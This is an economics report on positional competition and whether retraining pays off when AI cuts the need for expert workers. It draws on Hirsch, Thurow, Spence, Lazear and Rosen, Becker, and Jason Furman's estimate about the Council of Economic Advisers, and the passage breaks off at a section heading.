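# Positional Competition and the Limits of Upskilling When AI Reduces the Demand for Skill

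## The claim and the terms it needs

Positional competition is competition in which a person's reward depends on rank among rivals rather than absolute level of skill. In a race, for example, if every runner gets faster by the same amount, the same runner wins. Economists and philosophers have used the idea since the 1970s to explain why people spend so much on houses, schooling and status and often end up where they began. In the debate about artificial intelligence and work, the idea is the basis of a five-step argument that gives a reason to doubt retraining as a remedy. Business leaders already turn to that remedy, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke complained in the Taipei Times in 2026.

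1. AI lets fewer experts do the same work.
2. The number of expert posts (jobs that require scarce training or experience and pay more than the jobs open to people without it) stays flat or falls.
3. Many people train for those posts.
4. Employers choose from a better-trained queue.
5. Employers hire the same number of people as before, or fewer.

If all five hold, training changes who gets the posts but not how many there are. Each trainee who succeeds takes a post that someone else would have had.

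Two recent sources illustrate steps in the claim, that AI reduces the need for skilled labor and that people respond by training more. On the podcast episode *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), the host, Scott Wallsten, recalled that a year earlier an empirical economics paper took a trained economist, probably an assistant, and several months. Furman, a Harvard economist, had typed one sentence into a system he built and had a paper three hours later. In interviews for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), computer science students said they expected fewer jobs for new graduates and saw new skills, or a master's degree, as the way to stay competitive, though two of them felt no such pressure.

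The argument depends mostly on step 2, which does not follow from step 1. Bruenig (2012), in *The error almost everyone makes about individual economic advancement*, explains the idea behind step 2: if everyone had a PhD, an MD, an MBA and a law degree, there would still be only so many high-paying jobs. (Bruenig guesses that 95% of the public disbelieves this or has never considered it.) This report uses "fixed posts" to mean the assumption that the number of expert posts does not change when more people qualify or wages fall.

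The number of posts can be fixed in this sense and still change over time. A profession could grow every year, for example, while a licensing board sets the intake. AI could also halve a profession while the number of remaining posts still responds to supply, because a larger pool of qualified people, and the lower wages that come with it, leads employers to hire some they would otherwise have turned away. Whether training is wasted depends more on this responsiveness than on whether the profession is growing or shrinking.

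### Hirsch and positional goods

The idea goes back to the economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional good". Hirsch divided the economy into the material economy, which produces things that technology keeps making more plentiful, and the positional economy, which consists of things that growth cannot multiply. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), an essay on the book, illustrates the difference with ice hockey. Any number of fans can watch a game on television without spoiling it for one another, but the arena has a limited number of seats.

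Hirsch never defined positional goods precisely, and later writers have supplied several definitions. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's original idea as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, without lowering their quality, at least in the short or medium term. Examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs. Such goods are "positional" because access to them depends on how much a person has of something else, usually money, relative to other people. For jobs, it depends on relative qualifications. If there are three attractive openings and many applicants, the three best-qualified applicants get them, however good the fourth may be.

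Hirsch described three possible outcomes when more people want such a good than can have it. The good may become crowded, as a suburb does. Its price may rise, as in an auction. Or, in the case of jobs, employers may screen harder, so that candidates need more education for posts that once required less. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen quotes Hirsch's summary of positional competition, "what winners win, losers lose", and the best-known line from Hirsch's book, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better".

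Hirsch called this a zero-sum game, which is only roughly right. Tyssedal points out that a good in nearly fixed supply can still expand a little, so one person's gain need not exactly equal another's loss. The contest also uses up years and tuition fees, which makes the total negative. Holt (2016) describes in *Three Distributive Problems of the Twenty Fist Century* how highly qualified people who miss the top posts take the jobs one level below, and the people who used to hold those jobs move down in turn. As a result, some people who never entered the competition also lose from it.

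The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift later redefined a positional good as any good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. A degree is a positional good by that definition. For Hirsch, the positional good was the job, and the degree was a means of getting it. Tyssedal argues that Hirsch's version is more basic, which seems correct for the present question. A degree serves to put its holder ahead of other applicants only because there are too few desirable jobs. If employers create more of them, the same degree becomes an ordinary investment again.

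Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, called Hirsch's central assertion about economic growth fallacious, and Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, thinks Hirsch's book takes a sound idea in a needlessly gloomy direction. But the argument about training does not need Hirsch's theory of growth. It needs the narrower claim that the number of skilled posts does not rise when more people train for them. Hirsch's own example does not establish this for most expert posts, a problem neither critic's complaint addresses. His example was the leadership job, which is scarce because each leader has less authority when more people share it. A hospital that hires a second radiographer does not diminish the first one's job in this way. Anyone who wants to extend the argument to radiographers, programmers or accountants therefore needs some other reason why the number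 of posts should not rise, such as a fixed budget, a licensing rule, or a limit on how much of the work anybody wants to buy.

### Private and social return

The private return to training is what the trainee earns from it. The social return is what the training adds to the whole economy after subtracting the losses to others. The two can differ greatly, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose twenty equally able people apply for ten expert posts, and employers choose among equals at random. Over a career, a post pays $400,000 more than the next best job. A training course costs $50,000, and employers prefer applicants who have taken it. At first nobody has taken it, and everyone's chance of a post is one half. Then one applicant takes the course and becomes certain of a post. This raises the applicant's expected earnings by $200,000, so the private return, after the fee, is $150,000.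 The other nineteen now compete for nine posts, and between them they lose $200,000 in expected earnings. If the course teaches nothing useful, the social return is a loss of $50,000, which is the fee.

If all twenty applicants take the course, everyone's chance returns to one half, and together they have spent $1 million. But an applicant who skips it while the other nineteen take it gets no post, giving up $200,000 in expected earnings to save $50,000. Holt quotes Hirsch on this kind of trap: "choice in the small does not provide choice in the large". A subsidy does not help either, because if the government pays the fee, the private return rises without changing the social return.

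The example reaches its pessimistic conclusion by assuming both that the number of posts is fixed and that training adds little to the work. If the course does make people better at the job, and only those who get posts use what they learned, each post-holder must produce an extra $100,000 over a career to cover the $1 million cost, which is not an unreasonable amount. The required amount is lower if the ten who miss out also use their training in whatever work they find. So training can be worth its cost to society even when the number of posts is fixed. If better-trained applicants lead employers to create posts, three new ones would cover the full cost, provided that pay reflects what people produce.

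### Three meanings of "compressed demand"

People often state Step 1 loosely, as the claim that AI "compresses the demand for skill". This can mean at least three things, which have different consequences for someone deciding whether to train.

Reduced demand for skill can mean that the work needs fewer expert hours. Suppose an office needed ten analysts to write its reports and, with AI, needs only four. Those four need as much skill as before, perhaps more, but there are fewer jobs unless clients respond by ordering more reports. The argument about positional competition fits this case best, because training still makes a person a better analyst but doesn't increase the number of jobs.

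A reduced demand for skill can also mean that the output gap between strong and weak workers narrows, which is called skill compression. Say a strong analyst used to write ten reports a month and a weak one six, and with AI they write thirteen and twelve. The number of jobs may not change, but the employer now has less reason to pay more for the better analyst, and may come to treat the two as interchangeable and choose by price (the commoditization of labour). Training that turns a weak worker into a strong one then brings a smaller return, both for the trainee and for everyone else. Competition need not ease as the reward for being better shrinks, because people will keep competing for these jobs as long as they pay more than others. Employers who can no longer tell candidates apart by their technical work must then look at something else. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) builds a model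 of this kind for "pre-docs", the research assistants who hope to enter economics PhD programmes. As AI takes over technical execution, the contest moves to scarcer talents such as generating ideas, and the paper predicts that the path into the profession will become longer.

In its remaining sense, the phrase means that more people can do the job. AI lowers the entry barrier, which is the expertise a person needs to do an occupation's work at a professional level. Work that once took three years to learn takes three months. Newcomers gain, but people who have already spent three years training lose, and the job may stop being an expert one because the scarcity that held up its pay has gone. The danger to a trainee is that their skill becomes obsolete, which can happen even when nobody is queuing for jobs. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a related case, in which AI makes a skill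 easier to teach and also lowers its wage. Workers in the model earn what their skill adds to output, and they find work without waiting for a vacancy.

In the first situation, a person needs to know how many jobs there will be. In the second, a cheap course may be worth taking when an expensive one is not. In the third, a short course may be all anyone needs.

### Furman's ten people

Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House's in-house economics office, from 2013 to the start of 2017, gives the clearest concrete picture of the first situation. In October 2026 he told Axios that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists (Irwin, 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*), which displeased former colleagues. On November 1 Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, made the claim more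 carefully and, if anything, made it larger.

The office Furman ran had about 35 people. Around ten were senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and roughly another ten were junior staff who were planning or pursuing a PhD. Furman believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the whole office did. He bases this partly on his time as a junior staffer in the 1990s, when he wrote short memos on economic data, drafted reports and worked on speeches for two chairs, Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. He thinks AI under their direction could easily do 95 percent of that work.

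Furman thinks that protection from AI depends on a job's mix of tasks, not on seniority or talent. The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) spends the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, while junior staffers, and even some economists with decades of experience, mostly write analysis on a computer and email it to the people who use it. The National Economic Council, another White House office, hires similar young people, but they run meetings and build coalitions, so Furman thinks most of them are safer than more senior staff at the CEA. He doubts that measures of AI exposure, which score how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, would capture this difference.

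He offers one former chair's estimate about one small and unusual office, in a post that he warns contains almost no data. He says that what he describes is "not complete automation", and that his view may be wrong but is "not so obviously wrong". The AI in his account works under Stiglitz and Yellen, and he does not say that an untrained person with AI could replace an economist. He also separates reproducing what the office did from working out what such an office should do in future, which he calls the more important question.

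Still, if the estimate were right and the White House acted on it, the result would illustrate steps 1 to 5 on a small scale. About 25 posts would go. The ten people who remained would need as much expertise as before, and another hundred economics PhDs would not by themselves create an eleventh post.

The five steps treat training and posts as separate, but at the CEA they partly coincide, because people learn to do the senior job by working in the junior one. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) quotes former CEA economist Claudia Sahm, who listed what Furman's old staff had gone on to found and run and wrote that "No model does that". If the junior posts disappear, a course is a poor substitute for them.

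Sahm followed this with a Bloomberg Opinion column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). In one of her examples, the president asked why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans still could not find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff searched every dataset they could find and wrote several memos. Sahm argues that AI would have sped up the data work but would not have written a better answer, because nobody had one at the time. She grants that having young economists mind machines all day would waste their talent, but in her view employers choose how to design those jobs, and nothing about AI makes that choice for them.

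### What would settle it

The main objection is that the amount of work is not fixed. Irwin also reports that Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US Department of Health and Human Services, built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices then needed more economists, because faster research raised the demand for research. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes the optimists' version of this objection for the whole economy, in which displaced workers learn new skills and move into better-paid roles.

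Furman's estimate and Mulligan's experience point in opposite directions, and more anecdotes about government economists will not settle which is right. Payroll records and job adverts can show whether expert posts are disappearing where AI has spread, though they are weaker evidence of the cause. Experiments that give AI to some workers and not to others measure the gap between strong and weak workers, but they provide little evidence about how many people an employer would then hire. Past expansions of education are relevant to step 5. When the queue of applicants became better educated, employers may have created more skilled jobs, or they may only have asked for higher qualifications to do the same work, which is credential inflation. Examinations with a fixed number of places are the pure case, because their rules make step 2 true.

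Trials of training programmes, which seem to be the most direct evidence, can overstate the social return to training. The usual trial compares people who got the training with similar people who did not. If the trainees took jobs that the comparison group would otherwise have had, that loss, called the displacement effect, widens the difference between the two groups and makes the programme look better. To find the social return, researchers also have to follow people in places where nobody got the training.

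## Models in which training only changes who gets the job

In models from between 1972 and 1981, economists described four reasons why a person can gain more from training than the whole economy does. Two of the models hold the number of good jobs fixed, and people train to get ahead of one another. In the other two, everyone who qualifies can have a good job, but employers cannot tell who is able, so people spend money or effort on appearing able. The difference matters for retraining because creating more expert jobs would ease the first problem but might not ease the second.

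### The job queue

Lester Thurow argued in "Education and Economic Equality", a 1972 article in *The Public Interest*, that people mostly compete for jobs rather than on wages. Economics textbooks usually describe wage competition, in which someone who wants a job can offer to do it for less, and wages adjust until employers want as many workers as there are people willing to work at that pay. In Thurow's model, each job carries its own wage, and an applicant cannot win it by offering to take less. Workers learn most of what the job requires after they start, so the employer wants whoever will be cheapest to train. Employers cannot observe that cost in advance, so they guess it from an applicant's background, especially schooling, on the reasoning that someone who got through four years of university will probably learn quickly. Applicants in effect form a queue ordered by expected training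 cost. Those at the front get the best jobs, those behind them get the next best, and so on until the jobs run out.

The number of good jobs in this model depends on things like technology and the customs that govern pay, not on how educated the applicants are. Suppose a town has ten analyst jobs, ten clerical jobs and thirty workers. The ten workers with degrees are analysts, another ten are clerks, and the remaining ten do casual work. If the casual workers all earn degrees, the twenty graduates fill the analyst and clerical jobs, and the former clerks end up in casual work even though they have done nothing differently.

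If workers competed on wages, the clerks could instead expect higher pay, because people without degrees would have become scarcer. In a passage that Econlib (2013) reproduces, Thurow argues that another person's extra education can never hurt a less educated worker under wage competition, but that education may become "a defensive necessity" under job competition, as it did for the clerks, who needed degrees to have a chance of keeping their jobs.

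Econlib also roughly equates job competition with signalling, the theory that a degree mostly reveals ability rather than creating it. This comparison obscures the possibility, in Thurow's model, that schooling really does make a graduate cheaper to train. That would save the employer money but wouldn't add an eleventh analyst job. So evidence that a course teaches something real doesn't by itself refute the claim that it mainly changes who gets hired.

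### One hundred posts and two hundred applicants

The earlier example had twenty applicants for ten posts. A larger version shows how strong the pressure to train can be and what happens when newcomers join. Suppose 200 equally good applicants want 100 expert posts. Each post is worth $50,000 more than the fallback job over the time a person holds it. A training course costs $10,000, and employers always prefer a trained applicant to an untrained one.

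If only one of the 200 applicants trains, that person's chance of getting a post rises from one half to nearly one, and they gain $15,000 after the fee. Each of the other 199 loses about $126 in expected earnings, which hardly anyone would notice.

If all 200 train, each applicant's chance of getting a post returns to one half and the group is $2 million poorer, less any output that the training adds. Nobody gains by skipping the course, because training raises a person's expected earnings by at least $25,000 before the fee, however many others train. People would therefore still buy the course at $24,000, and the 200 applicants would then spend $4.8 million to compete for posts that are together worth $5 million more than the fallback jobs.

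Newcomers make this worse. With the fee at $10,000, training remains worthwhile for an applicant until there are 500 trained people for the 100 posts, when a one-in-five chance of an extra $50,000 just covers the fee. By then the trainees have together spent $5 million on fees, which is as much as the expert posts pay above the fallback job, so the average trainee is no better off than someone who took the fallback job and never applied.

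If 200 people train and only the 100 who get expert posts use what they learned, each of those 100 must produce an extra $20,000, twice the fee, for the training to cover its cost. If the course also adds $5,000 of output in a fallback job, the required gain falls to $15,000 per post. With 500 trainees and no use for the course outside the expert posts, the required gain is $50,000 per post.

A programme that breaks even for the economy in this sense can still leave its trainees worse off. If pay depends on the job rather than the worker, as in Thurow's model, employers or their customers receive the extra $2 million of output, while the applicants have paid $2 million in fees. A government that measures programmes by total output could conclude that this one broke even, although the trainees would have lost an average of $10,000 each.

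### Looking able

In the example above, training is wasteful because the posts are fixed. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) reaches a similar result without that assumption. In its model, a signal is something costly that lets an employer infer ability it cannot see. A Group I worker is worth 1 to an employer and a Group II worker is worth 2. Employers cannot tell them apart when hiring, but they can see education, which does not raise either worker's output. Each unit of education costs a Group I worker 1 and a Group II worker one half, perhaps because abler students find it easier.

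Suppose employers believe that workers with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, are worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1. Reaching y\* then raises a worker's pay by 1. Group I workers will not get that much education if y\* is more than 1, because it would cost them more than they gain. The more able Group II workers will get it as long as y\* is less than 2, because each unit costs them half as much. So at any y\* between 1 and 2, Group II gets the education, Group I gets none, and employers find that their belief was correct. Nothing in the market pushes y\* toward the lower end of that range.

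Signalling can leave everybody worse off. If the groups are equally large and no one signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. If y\* is 1.2, Group I workers get 1 and Group II workers get 2 minus 0.6 in education costs, which is 1.4. Raising y\* to 1.8 lowers Group II's net pay to 1.1 and gives employers no new information. The abler group can gain from signalling if it is small. When it makes up only a fifth of workers, the average wage without signalling is 1.2, and at a y\* of 1.1 its members get 1.45 after education costs. But the other workers' pay falls from 1.2 to 1, and total net pay still falls by the amount spent on education.

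Spence considered the objection that sorting people has value of its own, because an economy needs the right people in the right jobs, and called it "well founded". The amount of waste then depends on the alternatives, such as a test or a trial period, which may sort people with fewer resources. Raising the requirement is still wasteful, because a higher y\* uses up more resources to produce the same sorting.

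The model has another equilibrium, which is closer to credential inflation. Employers believe that anyone below y\* belongs to Group I, and that people at or above it are an average mix. If the groups are equal in size and y\* is less than 0.5, everyone gets the education and earns 1.5, the same as if no one had studied. The degree is then a stable requirement from which employers learn nothing, and people keep getting it because an applicant without it would earn only 1. This can happen even when education costs both groups the same and so could never separate them.

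A related problem arises when people overwork. Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales*, examined working conditions. The paper starts from the standard model of perfect competition, in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. It then adds indicators, which are easily observed characteristics that people use to predict things they cannot see, and examines the distortions that follow. In the rat race, the indicator is how fast a person is willing to work.

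In an invented example, an able worker on an assembly line produces $30 an hour at a comfortable pace, and a weaker one produces $20. The employer cannot measure each person's output, so everyone on a line is paid the line's average, which is $25 if the two kinds are mixed equally. The employer then opens a faster line. The able worker produces $32 an hour there but would pay $4 an hour to avoid the strain. The weaker worker would pay $13 to avoid it, and so stays on the slow line for $20. The able worker has good reason to switch, because the faster line leaves them with the equivalent of $28 instead of $25. But the faster pace adds only $2 to their output, less than the $4 they would pay to avoid it. Able workers would be better off with a line to themselves at the comfortable pace, but the weaker workers would join it.

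Neither model depends on a shortage of good jobs. In Spence's example, employers would pay 2 to any number of able workers. Wasteful training might therefore continue even if AI created enough expert jobs to end the queue for them. As long as employers cannot see ability, applicants still have a reason to get training that makes them look able.

### The tournament

A tournament is a contest in which relative performance determines pay or who gets a post. Lazear and Rosen (1981) gave the standard analysis in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. In their basic set-up, contestants choose how much to invest in skill before entering the market, so the model is one of training, though it is often described as one of effort at work.

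Two identical people compete. Each one's output is the sum of the skill they acquired, e, and luck. Whoever produces more gets the prize W1, and the other gets W2. It makes no difference whether the winner is ahead by a little or a lot. A contestant's expected payoff is the chance of winning times W1, plus the chance of losing times W2, minus C(e), the cost of acquiring skill e. Each contestant keeps investing until one more unit of skill costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. Since they are identical, both choose the same amount, and the result is

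C'(e) = (W1 − W2)g(0).

C'(e) is the marginal cost of skill, or the cost of one more unit for a person who already has e. It rises as e rises. The function g gives the relative likelihood of each gap in luck between the two contestants, and g(0) is its value when their luck is equal. g(0) measures how much a slight lead in skill raises the chance of winning when the contestants are otherwise level. If luck varies a lot, a slight lead rarely decides the contest, so g(0) is small.

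How hard contestants train depends only on the difference between the prizes. If the winner gets $90,000 and the loser $40,000, raising both prizes by $20,000 gives contestants no reason to train harder, because they receive the extra money win or lose. Raising only the winner's prize by $50,000 doubles the gap, and contestants go on training until the last unit of skill costs twice what it did. The level of the prizes affects only whether people enter. A government could therefore raise pay equally in the expert job and the fallback job without making people already competing for expert jobs train harder, while narrowing the pay gap would lead them to train less.

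In equilibrium both contestants have the same skill, so luck decides who wins, as it would if neither had trained. This resembles the 100-post example, but the conclusion differs because skill here is productive. If a unit of skill produces output worth V, it is efficient for people to invest in training until C'(e) equals V. Lazear and Rosen showed that competition among firms leads to this level of investment. If a firm sets too wide a gap, its workers overinvest, and a rival can attract them all by offering a smaller gap, since what they save on training exceeds the output lost. The gap settles at V divided by g(0), where the tournament is as efficient as paying each worker for what they produce.

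Vice-presidents who work hard in the hope of becoming president may produce a great deal, even though only one can be promoted. This is the best reply to the view that competing for rank is always wasteful. Lazear and Rosen use the same case to explain why a person's salary might triple on the day of promotion even though their skills do not.

However, this reply relies on the model's assumption that one firm pays both prizes and competes with other firms to attract contestants. A hospital choosing radiographers pays only the applicants it hires. The others work elsewhere, at wages the hospital does not control. It therefore cannot attract applicants by raising the losers' prize to make the contest less intense, so competition does not bring the gap between the prizes to the efficient level.

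In another invented example, a unit of skill is worth $1,000 and each person's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units. Then g(0) is about 0.028 and the efficient pay gap is about $35,400. If an expert post pays $50,000 more than the alternative, people train too much, because they continue until the last unit costs $1,410. With a gap of $25,000 they stop when the last unit costs only $705, which is too early. If the standard deviation of luck were 5 units instead of 10, the last unit would cost $2,820 at the $50,000 gap.

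Employers have good reason to rank workers only in some circumstances. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* analyses one employer with many risk-averse workers, whose output depends on their effort and on a shock common to all of them. Without the common shock, paying each worker under a separate contract is better than a tournament. When the shock is uncertain enough, the tournament is better, because comparing workers with one another removes the shock's effect on their pay. A new AI tool that raises everyone's output by an amount the employer can't judge looks like a shock of this kind. If so, the spread of AI could make employers rely more on rank, at least until they learn how much to expect from workers who use it.

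### Becker and human capital

The case for mass retraining usually rests on a different model. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) treats training and education as investments that pay off in later earnings. Training makes a person more productive, and employers who compete for workers have to pay for the extra output. In the 100-post example, suppose the course adds $15,000 to what a person produces in any job, and pay rises by the same amount. All 200 applicants then gain $5,000 after the fee, regardless of who gets the expert posts. These gains come from the extra output, so they don't reduce what other applicants earn.

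There is strong evidence that education pays. *Human Capital Revisited* (Becker, 1994) reports that high school and college greatly raise incomes in the United States, even after subtracting costs and adjusting for ability and family background, and that data from over a hundred countries show something similar. But these are private returns, which the displacement effect can inflate just as it inflates the results of training trials. Adjusting for ability accounts for the possibility that abler people get more schooling, but it doesn't correct for displacement.

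Becker accepts that "credentialism obviously exists" but doubts that it explains most of the link between schooling and earnings. He argues that companies want to know how someone will behave at work, where they must please customers and get along with colleagues, and that success in the undisciplined atmosphere of a university is weak evidence of that. If employers wanted only information, teenagers could go straight into jobs, and six years of work would reveal more about them than six more years of school.

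This is a good argument against the idea that degrees are only signals, but it explains less well why wasteful signalling would stop. In Spence's model, an applicant who skips the degree looks like someone who couldn't get one, so a teenager who goes straight to work may never get the job that would let them prove otherwise. The argument also doesn't count against Thurow's job-queue model, because the graduates in it may be as trainable as employers suppose.

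Becker also points to the 1970s, when the earnings advantage of American college graduates fell and economists worried about "overeducated Americans". In the 1980s the advantage rose to its highest level in fifty years and the worry disappeared. This counts against the view that the country had permanently run out of uses for graduates. It does not show that graduates' output accounts for the whole rise, because the gap also widens when less-educated workers' pay falls. Becker notes that real wages of people who did not finish high school had fallen by more than 30 percent since the early 1970s. Lower demand for unskilled work would produce that fall, and so would better-educated people pushing them down the queue for jobs.

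### When training is purely positional

For training to change only who gets the job, the number of posts must be fixed, pay must depend on the post rather than on who holds it, employers must select by rank, and the additional training must add little to output. Each of the four models relies on a different subset of these conditions.

| Model | Number of good jobs | What determines pay | How people get the good jobs | What the extra training or effort produces |
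|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thurow | Fixed | The job | Place in the queue | Lower training costs for employers |
| Spence | Open to all who qualify | What employers infer about the worker | Reaching a set level of education | Nothing, in the main example |
| Akerlof | Open to all who keep up | Average output at that pace | Working at the required pace | Some output, but less than it costs |
| Lazear and Rosen | Fixed | Prizes set in advance | Rank | Output that covers its cost, if firms compete for contestants |

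A fixed number of posts is the condition most likely to fail, since employers may hire more experts when experts' wages fall. In the 100-post example, one new post for every five people trained would be enough to repay the fees, if pay reflects output.

If pay can fall, people have much less incentive to overtrain. Trained applicants who miss out offer to work for less, and the premium shrinks. Once it drops below $20,000, a 50% chance of a post is no longer worth the $10,000 fee, and some of the 200 stop taking the course. Existing experts lose, while employers and their customers gain. Where a union agreement, a public pay scale or custom holds wages up, the queue of trained applicants remains.

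The contest can escalate because employers select by rank. After all 200 applicants have taken one $10,000 course, they have the same incentive to take a second, and once everyone has taken both, the group has spent $4 million. If employers instead set a pass mark and chose by lottery among those who reached it, applicants would have no reason to train beyond the mark. Lazear and Rosen found that a suitable fixed standard can encourage as much useful investment as a contest, so ending selection by rank need not reduce skill. However, employers rarely hire by lottery. They are more likely to raise the pass mark when too many people reach it, which brings back selection by rank.

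The last condition depends on how much the additional training adds compared with its cost. Useful training is still excessive if the last unit costs $1,410 and produces $1,000. Training can also be excessive when colleagues share its benefits, though such sharing might be expected to make people train too little. *A Spillover-Based Theory of Credentialism* (Bidner, 2010) describes a model in which overinvestment is widespread even though each worker's investment helps others.

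Except in examinations with a fixed number of places, each condition usually holds only to some degree, and a course can be partly an investment and partly a way to get ahead of other applicants.

### AI and the pre-doctoral market

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* applies several of these ideas to economics pre-docs. These research assistants often accept much lower pay than finance or technology firms would offer. In exchange, they expect a strong recommendation letter from the professor they work for. Admissions committees trust these letters because professors want to protect their reputations. The number of PhD places is fixed, and committees rank the candidates.

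In the model, AI then gives every assistant the same boost. More of them do work good enough to earn a strong letter, but the number of places stays the same, so a strong letter is less likely to win one. For instance, if 100 applicants with strong letters compete for 50 places, each has a one in two chance. If AI raises the number of strong letters to 200, the chance falls to one in four. Assistants can end up worse off even though all of them are more productive.

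AI also makes the letters less informative. The paper uses the term "effort laundering" for handing in polished routine work, such as code or a literature review, that took the assistant little thought. Professors used to infer ability and diligence from such work. In Spence's terms, a signal separates people only if it takes abler people less effort to produce, and AI makes clean code easy for everyone to produce. An applicant may still need to show clean code, since its absence would look bad. Professors in the model respond by giving more weight to work they can watch being done.

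The number of research assistant jobs depends on how professors use AI. If it mostly replaces assistants' work, professors want fewer assistants, but if it mostly makes good assistants better, small and highly skilled teams become more valuable. Professors who aim for many papers automate work and hire assistants to manage projects, while those who aim for a few excellent papers look for assistants with ideas.

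The paper is theoretical and does not measure AI's effect on admissions. Its best real-world parallel is economics journals before generative AI. It cites David Card and Stefano DellaVigna's finding that annual submissions to the top five journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the journals published fewer articles. Acceptance rates fell from about 15 percent to 6 percent, and the average paper became almost three times as long. Some of the extra pages surely improved the papers, though it is doubtful that all of them did, and an author who left them out risked losing a place in the journal to someone who included them.

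PhD admissions fit the pessimistic conditions unusually well, because funding and supervision limit the number of places and candidates cannot compete for them by accepting a lower stipend. A company hiring programmers can expand more easily. The paper recommends that candidates disclose how they used AI, and that professors hold short oral examinations and check whether results can be replicated. These measures would help committees choose the right candidates but would not create more places.

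## Models of how AI changes the demand for expertise and its supply

When programmers' pay falls, how many more programmers a company hires depends on how much more its customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this response with the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Similar models of AI and expertise can reach opposite conclusions about inequality partly because they use different elasticities.

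### Pay when the number of posts can change

Suppose an occupation has L qualified workers, each producing A units of output, and call the demand elasticity s. To sell one percent more output, the occupation has to cut its price by 1/s percent. A worker's pay is the price of a unit times the number of units they produce. A rise in productivity therefore affects pay in two ways: each worker has more to sell, but everything the occupation sells gets cheaper. A rise in the number of workers only makes the output cheaper. For small changes,

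dlnw = (1 − 1/s) dlnA − (1/s) dlnL

where dlnw, dlnA and dlnL are the proportional changes in the wage, in productivity and in the number of qualified workers. The formula assumes that pay adjusts until employers want to hire everyone who qualifies, and that nothing else changes demand. Doubling productivity is a large change, so the table uses the exact version.

| Demand elasticity | Pay if AI doubles productivity | Pay if training adds 10% more workers | Occupation's total pay if training adds 10% more workers |
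|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 50% | Falls 17% | Falls 9% |
| 1 | No change | Falls 9% | No change |
| 2 | Rises 41% | Falls 5% | Rises 5% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, customers want only a little more of the work even when it gets much cheaper. Few people would file more tax returns if filing became easier, for example. For sales to double, the price has to fall by three quarters, so each worker sells twice the output at a quarter of the old price and earns half as much. At an elasticity of 2, the price has to fall by only about 30 percent, so pay rises.

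Training more people lowers pay in all three rows. A higher elasticity makes the fall smaller but never turns it into a rise.

When the elasticity is exactly 1, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price. This fixes the occupation's total wage bill, but not its number of jobs. Suppose 100 experts earn $100,000 each, and ten more people qualify, leaving jobs that paid $60,000. All 110 find expert work, but they share the same $10 million and earn about $90,900 each. The ten newcomers together gain about $309,000 a year, while the 100 existing experts lose about $909,000, so workers as a group are $600,000 a year worse off.

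However, customers now get 10 percent more work for the same money, and the extra work is worth about $953,000 a year to them. If the newcomers' old jobs paid what they produced, the economy as a whole gains about $353,000 a year. A course costing $10,000 per person would pay for itself in under four months. So training can be well worth its cost even though each trainee gains at other workers' expense. If the number of posts were fixed, the newcomers would have displaced ten experts, and customers would have gained only if the newcomers did the work better.

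When a pay scale holds wages steady, the number of qualified people again has no effect on the number of posts, which changes by (s − 1) times the change in productivity. Furman guesses that about ten people with AI could do most of the work of 35, which is roughly a 3.5-fold rise in productivity. If the office keeps its pay scale and the White House responds to cheaper analysis as customers respond to cheaper goods, the office would have 10 posts at an elasticity (s) of zero, about 19 at 0.5, all 35 at 1 and about 120 at 2. Mulligan reports that his offices needed more economists after he built AI tools, which fits an elasticity above 1.

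### The "lump of labour" charge

Economists often accuse people who say there are only so many jobs of committing the "lump of labour" fallacy, a term the British economist David Schloss coined in 1891. This is the belief that an economy has a set amount of work, so that any work a machine or a newcomer does leaves less for everyone else. Bruenig's remark that there would still be only so many high-paying jobs if everyone had a PhD looks like a clear example. In that case, work that needs a PhD would become cheaper, and employers would buy more of it. Customers who saved money on one service would also spend it on others, which somebody would have to provide.

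This account depends on AI lowering prices by a lot. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) describes the payments company Block, which announced that it was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI. The article then argues that prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them.

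Suppose AI takes over half the work in an occupation where pay stays the same and the elasticity of demand is 2. If AI does its half almost for free, the price falls by half and customers buy four times as much. Each unit needs half as much human work, so the number of jobs doubles. But if AI does its half for only 5 percent less than people did, the price falls by 2.5 percent and customers buy about 5 percent more. People still lose half the work on each unit, so 47 percent of the jobs disappear. AI that is barely cheaper than a person can therefore do more harm to employment than AI that is far cheaper.

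The pessimistic claim is consistent with all of this because it concerns particular occupations. Demand for one kind of work can be inelastic even though the total amount of work in the economy has no limit. Someone who saves money on an accountant may spend it in restaurants, which creates jobs, but few of those jobs need accountancy and many may not require expertise at all. Trained accountants then compete for fewer accounting jobs while total employment stays high.

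I think the charge succeeds against anyone who says that an economy can never find more uses for skilled people.

The charge fails against the narrower claim that customers will not buy much more of one occupation's work. When the people making the charge use it to defend retraining, they also assume that the new work will need the skills people are now learning.

### Which tasks AI takes over

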